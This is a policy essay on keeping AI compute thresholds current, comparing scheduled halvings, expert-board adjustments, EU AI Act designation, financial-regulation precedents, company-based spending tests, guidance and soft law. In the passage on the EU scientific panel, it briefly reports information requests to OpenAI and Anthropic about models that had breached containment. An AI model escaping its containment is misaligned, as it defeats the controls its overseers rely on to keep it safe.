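Halving the threshold twice a year lowers it four-fold. This rate was set below the six-fold central estimate to limit the burden on developers if efficiency gains slow down. The schedule still drifts more slowly than a fixed threshold as long as efficiency improves more than two-fold a year. The table shows a year of six-fold drift with no action by the agency.

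| Time | Correct threshold | Error with a fixed 10^25 | Error under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6, before halving | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Month 6, after halving | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Month 12, before halving | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6-fold | 3-fold |
| Month 12, after halving | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6-fold | 1.5-fold |

The error peaks at three-fold. If the agency never acted, the threshold would stay within a ten-fold tolerance for nearly four years, compared with 15 months for a fixed number.

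The board adds little in a year like this. If its evidence were three months old and it made no allowance for the trend, its number would be less accurate than the scheduled one. The board is more useful when the schedule is wrong. With 20-fold drift, the schedule alone would leave the threshold ten times too high by month 12. If the board estimated the correct number at month 6 and the agency adopted it, the threshold would be about 4.5 times too high at month 12. The board could also correct a wrong starting threshold. If 10^25 had been ten times too high from the beginning, two four-fold adjustments on top of the halvings would bring the threshold to the right level within the year.

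Suppose that in month 3, testers find that a model trained with 10^24 operations can help an amateur make a pathogen. The agency could cover the model with an emergency order by month 4 or 5, whereas even a fast rulemaking would take until month 13. The order would expire around month 16 or 17, but by then the adjustments at months 6 and 12 could have brought the ordinary threshold below 10^24, so the model would stay covered even if a full rulemaking were unfinished.

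The clause would also make losing in court less damaging. Developers could challenge the agency's adjustments as badly reasoned, but not the halvings, which Congress wrote. If a judge struck down an adjustment, the threshold would return to the scheduled number, not to one years out of date.

The same structure could work for a threshold meant to follow the frontier, as the EU's is, if the number doubled every six months instead of halving. Erben and colleagues calculate that a regulator reviewing its threshold twice a year has to allow for roughly that much growth between reviews. With training runs growing 4.6-fold a year, the threshold would be at most about 2.3 times too low during the first year. It would still exempt the efficient models that Kaplan described, unless the board persuaded the agency to keep it low.

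## Can regulators avoid having to revise a number?

An outdated threshold does less damage when the law doesn't depend on it alone. Regulators can decide case by case whether a model is covered, cover companies instead of models, define coverage in words that still apply as the technology changes, or put numbers in documents that are easier to change. Each approach already exists somewhere in AI or financial law. Most give developers less certainty or make the rule harder to enforce.

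### Designating one model at a time

A designation is a decision that a rule covers a particular model or company, regardless of the threshold. Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel.

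The criteria are in Annex XIII. According to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act, they include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. Training compute is only one factor on the list.

This suits efficient models. If a company trained a leading model with 5 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could cover that model without lowering the threshold and bringing in hundreds of weaker ones. The company's duties would begin when the Commission informed it of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the company ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

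The Act also lets a company whose model passes 10^25 argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model isn't among the most advanced and should be exempt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the company, which has to comply while the Commission decides. Safety measures aren't grounds for exemption, because the Commission treats them as part of complying with the Act. Designation and exemption let the Commission correct for a threshold that is too high or too low, but only case by case.

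The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2, 2025. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for the next year, until its full enforcement powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 experts until June 1, 2026, ten months into that year, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

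The panel was still working out the scope of its initial work in late November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. Neither that article nor the Commission's page on the panel, updated the same month, mentions an alert or a designation, so there had probably been none.

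Designation still relies partly on numbers. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and that figure will become outdated as more businesses adopt AI. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes measuring reach by the number of people who directly interact with a model. The proposal addresses risks such as bias, which can do widespread harm through a popular model that is far from the frontier. Regulators would still have to set a threshold for the number of people and revise it.

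### What happened to four financial companies

The United States has tried designation on large financial companies that aren't banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mainly of the heads of the financial regulators. The council could place a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure could threaten the whole financial system, and it designated four companies.

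| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council withdrew it |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council withdrew it after the company had shrunk by more than half |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council withdrew it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court struck it down |

MetLife won because the council had explained its decision badly. The council had said in its own guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it hadn't done so for MetLife. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal after the White House changed parties.

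The process was also slow. Congress created the council in July 2010, and it took three years to make its first designations. MetLife spent 17 months in the final stage of review. The council had used numerical thresholds, starting with $50 billion in assets, to decide which companies to examine.

The effort had some success. GE Capital sold off much of its business, partly to escape designation, and this made it less dangerous to the financial system. But a council that took 17 months to review an insurer's balance sheet would struggle with AI, because a model can be obsolete in that time.

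The European Commission has an advantage here because its guidelines treat everything a company later builds on the same large pretraining run as the same model. A designation should therefore carry over to later versions, including any that gain new abilities through reinforcement learning, and lapse only when the company trains a new base model.

Designation sacrifices predictability and some equality of treatment. A company learns that the law covers its model only when an official says so, and a rival with a similar model may escape because officials have not got to it yet. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic worked much like a designation, but without published criteria. The AI Act's criteria and its requirement for new reasons at reassessment guard against the worst of these problems, but they also mean more work for each model. With 36 people in the unit responsible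 for evaluating models, the Commission could manage a few designations a year but probably not dozens.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Regulators can also avoid revising a compute threshold by not using one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes that laws on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

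They expect such a test to need changing much less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Legislators without technical training can also follow a company's spending more easily than the contribution of reinforcement learning to a model's abilities.

By the formula used earlier, if the leading developers' spending doubled every year, a spending test aimed at those companies would become ten times too low in 40 months. A compute threshold would take 18 months, given 4.6-fold annual growth in the compute used for training runs.

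A spending test would also make coverage steadier. A company would stay covered however efficiently it trained its newest model, whereas most duties under California's SB 53 don't apply to models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The revenue tests in state laws don't solve this problem, because they apply only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that many risks don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or miss an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together as one capable system. A rule that applies to companies can also avoid having to define when a modified model becomes a new one, since the developer can report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found, in whatever form they arise.

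They compare this with finance, where products change quickly and much of the regulation applies to firms, and contrast it with drugs, where regulators approve each product. The record in banking supports the claim that size tests last, but it doesn't show that the thresholds remain appropriate. In 2010 Congress imposed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. It kept that threshold until 2018, when it raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply some of the rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, was under the lighter rules when it failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed those lighter rules for the failure.

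Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. Ordinary accounting may cause more trouble. Their sample wording covers work meant to produce models with reasoning comparable to a typical person's, and a company like Google or Meta would have to decide which salaries and chips count as part of that work.

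The worst gap in a spending test is that it leaves out companies that spend little. If a company spending $20 million can build or distill a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen, a $1 billion test wouldn't cover it. Lowering the amount wouldn't solve this for long. The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls at least as fast as the compute it requires, because computing also gets cheaper. A spending test aimed at a fixed capability would therefore become outdated at least as quickly as a compute threshold.

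Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that regulating the largest developers would still be necessary in that case. That is plausible, since those developers would encounter new dangers first, but it means that company-based coverage would have to accompany some rule about models rather than replace it.

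### Definitions that move with the field

The AI Act's underlying standard, "high-impact capabilities", needs no revision because the most advanced models define it, so it rises as soon as a better model comes out. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the level to change over time.

In practice, whether a company must notify the Commission still depends mostly on the number. The Commission is supposed to specify, by delegated act, the tools and benchmarks for assessing high-impact capabilities, but it put off the related criteria in early 2026. Until it adopts such an act, a company has to notify the Commission only if its model passes the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The open definition therefore mainly excludes weaker models above 10^25 and does little to bring in stronger models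 below it.

Relying more on the definition would be hard on developers, because they need to know before training whether the Act will cover them. The Commission expects a company to estimate its compute before a large pretraining run starts and to notify within two weeks if the total will pass the threshold. This estimate is manageable because it is based on the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

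No such calculation exists for "most advanced". Suppose a company starts a six-month training run in January, expecting to beat every model on the market. If two rivals release better models in June, the company will have prepared for duties that may not apply. Another company might expect a middling model, then find that a final stage of reinforcement learning has made the model the most advanced available. By then it would be too late to protect the model against theft during training.

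The company also cannot get a firm answer about its status in advance. Article 52 lets companies above the threshold contest their status, but it gives companies below the threshold no comparable way to find out theirs. The AI Office does encourage informal contact during training, which helps companies that trust the office.

A definition tied to the frontier also stops covering a dangerous model once enough better ones exist. Legislators who worry about a fixed capability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, could write that capability into the definition instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

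### Numbers in guidance

The guidelines show how much faster a regulator can move when the number isn't in the law. The AI Act's basic duties apply to every "general-purpose AI model", which the Act defines in words. The Commission supplied a number in its July 2025 guidelines. It will generally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

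The Commission opened its consultation on April 22 and published the guidelines on July 18, 87 days later. In that time it raised the number ten-fold, from 10^22 to 10^23, because it decided that the models it had used to justify the lower figure were unrepresentative. Academics and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. By comparison, even a fast delegated act would take about nine months.

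The Commission can't move the 10^25 threshold this way, because that figure is in the Act. But the guidelines also set out what counts toward it:

- If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples, keeps the best 10 and doesn't publish the data, the compute for all 100 counts.
- If a developer merges existing models, the compute used to train all of them counts, not just the largest, as Erben and colleagues had proposed.
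- If a developer distills a model from a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count.

The Commission could change any of these without asking Parliament or the Council. For instance, counting the teacher model's compute would bring many distilled models above 10^25 without changing the threshold.

Another number in the guidelines is partly self-adjusting. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The amount of compute needed to trigger those duties therefore rises as models grow. The fraction may still be too high. DeepSeek's R1 used about a quarter as much compute after pretraining as during it, so another company could have turned DeepSeek's base model into a reasoning model in the same way and stayed below one third.

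The guidelines can be revised quickly, but they lack legal force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them. But a company fined on the basis of the 10^23 figure could argue that its model lacks the generality the Act requires, and the Commission could withdraw the figure after a company had relied on it. Parliament and the Council also cannot veto the guidelines, as they could a delegated act.

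An American agency would take a bigger risk by putting a compute threshold in guidance. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court struck down EPA guidance on monitoring air pollution because the agency treated it as binding without putting it through notice and comment. If an AI agency strictly enforced a threshold set in guidance, a developer could make the same argument.

### Outside standards and soft law

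Agencies could also leave the number to a standards body, whose engineers may revise it every year or two. American law lets a regulation adopt a private standard by referring to it, a practice called incorporation by reference. But the regulation can adopt only a specific edition. When the standards body publishes a new one, the old edition remains the law until the agency changes the regulation, normally through notice and comment.

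Without this restriction, a private group could change binding law without telling the public, and companies on its committees could write rules for their competitors. But the restriction also removes most of the speed gained by relying on private standards. The workplace-safety agency OSHA has long based its rule on flammable liquids on the 1969 edition of a private fire code, although the publisher has revised the code many times since.

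OSHA copes partly by not penalizing employers who follow a newer standard that protects workers at least as well as the old one. An AI agency could be similarly lenient toward developers who followed a newer standard, but it couldn't use leniency to extend the law to models that the old standard left out.

Marchant proposes relying less on binding law. Soft law can apply across borders, and the people behind it can change it as soon as they agree and drop whatever doesn't work. In the article for the Carnegie Council, Marchant recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no such law in 2021.

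The usual objection to soft law is that nobody can enforce it, and Marchant's own research partly supports this. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 AI soft-law programs and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. The more effective programs had legitimacy and some indirect means of enforcement. For example, leading journals won't publish stem-cell research that breaks the field's agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore accepted guidelines, and courts may hold such companies liable for the resulting harm.

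Marchant also concedes that guidelines work less well when following them reduces profits, which is the main difficulty with making a compute threshold voluntary. A voluntary threshold would be very easy to update, but the developers with the most to lose from safety testing would be the most likely to ignore it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what Marchant recommends. The Commission mainly checks that companies that sign the code are following it, while those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act and can expect more requests for information. This gives companies a real incentive to sign, but only because the Act is binding. The legal obligations behind the code's safety commitments apply only to models with systemic risk, so the pressure to follow those commitments still depends largely on the 10^25 threshold.

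### The case against frequent revision

Some legal theorists would disagree with the assumption so far that slow revision is a failure. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. One is changing the rules so often that people can't use them to guide their actions.

The first drawback is that developers would find it harder to plan. Under the combined clause proposed earlier, a developer could start a run of 2 × 10^24 operations expecting to stay below the scheduled threshold of 5 × 10^24, but the agency could lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10^24 during the run. If the developer had known, it might have chosen a different size or bought better security.

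Frequent change also favors insiders. An essay in *The Federalist* (1788), usually attributed to James Madison, warned that unstable laws give an unfair advantage to "the sagacious, the enterprising, and the moneyed few". A large AI company can pay people to follow every half-yearly review and submit evidence, while a university lab or a small charity might manage to take part once. The company also has the best evidence, because it knows how its own models perform.

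The loss of consent is harder to repair. Elected legislators voted for the 10^25 threshold in the AI Act after months of public argument. If an expert board had changed it six times since, few people would know the current figure, and the companies and citizens affected would have had little chance to object. Notice and comment takes time, and much of that time goes to giving people that chance.

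These are good arguments against unpredictable change but weaker arguments for leaving a number alone, because a fixed number doesn't keep the law's effect fixed. As efficiency improves, the law stops covering new models with the capabilities legislators had in mind. Nobody voted for that change either, and the people the law was meant to protect get no notice of it or chance to comment.

A published schedule addresses most of the complaint about planning. Exempting training runs already under way addresses much of the rest, but leaves those models uncovered. Insiders would have less to gain if the agency had to publish the evidence behind each change. The legislature could restore consent by having the regulator's power expire unless legislators voted to renew it. The AI Act comes close, but the Commission's five-year power renews by default, without a vote.
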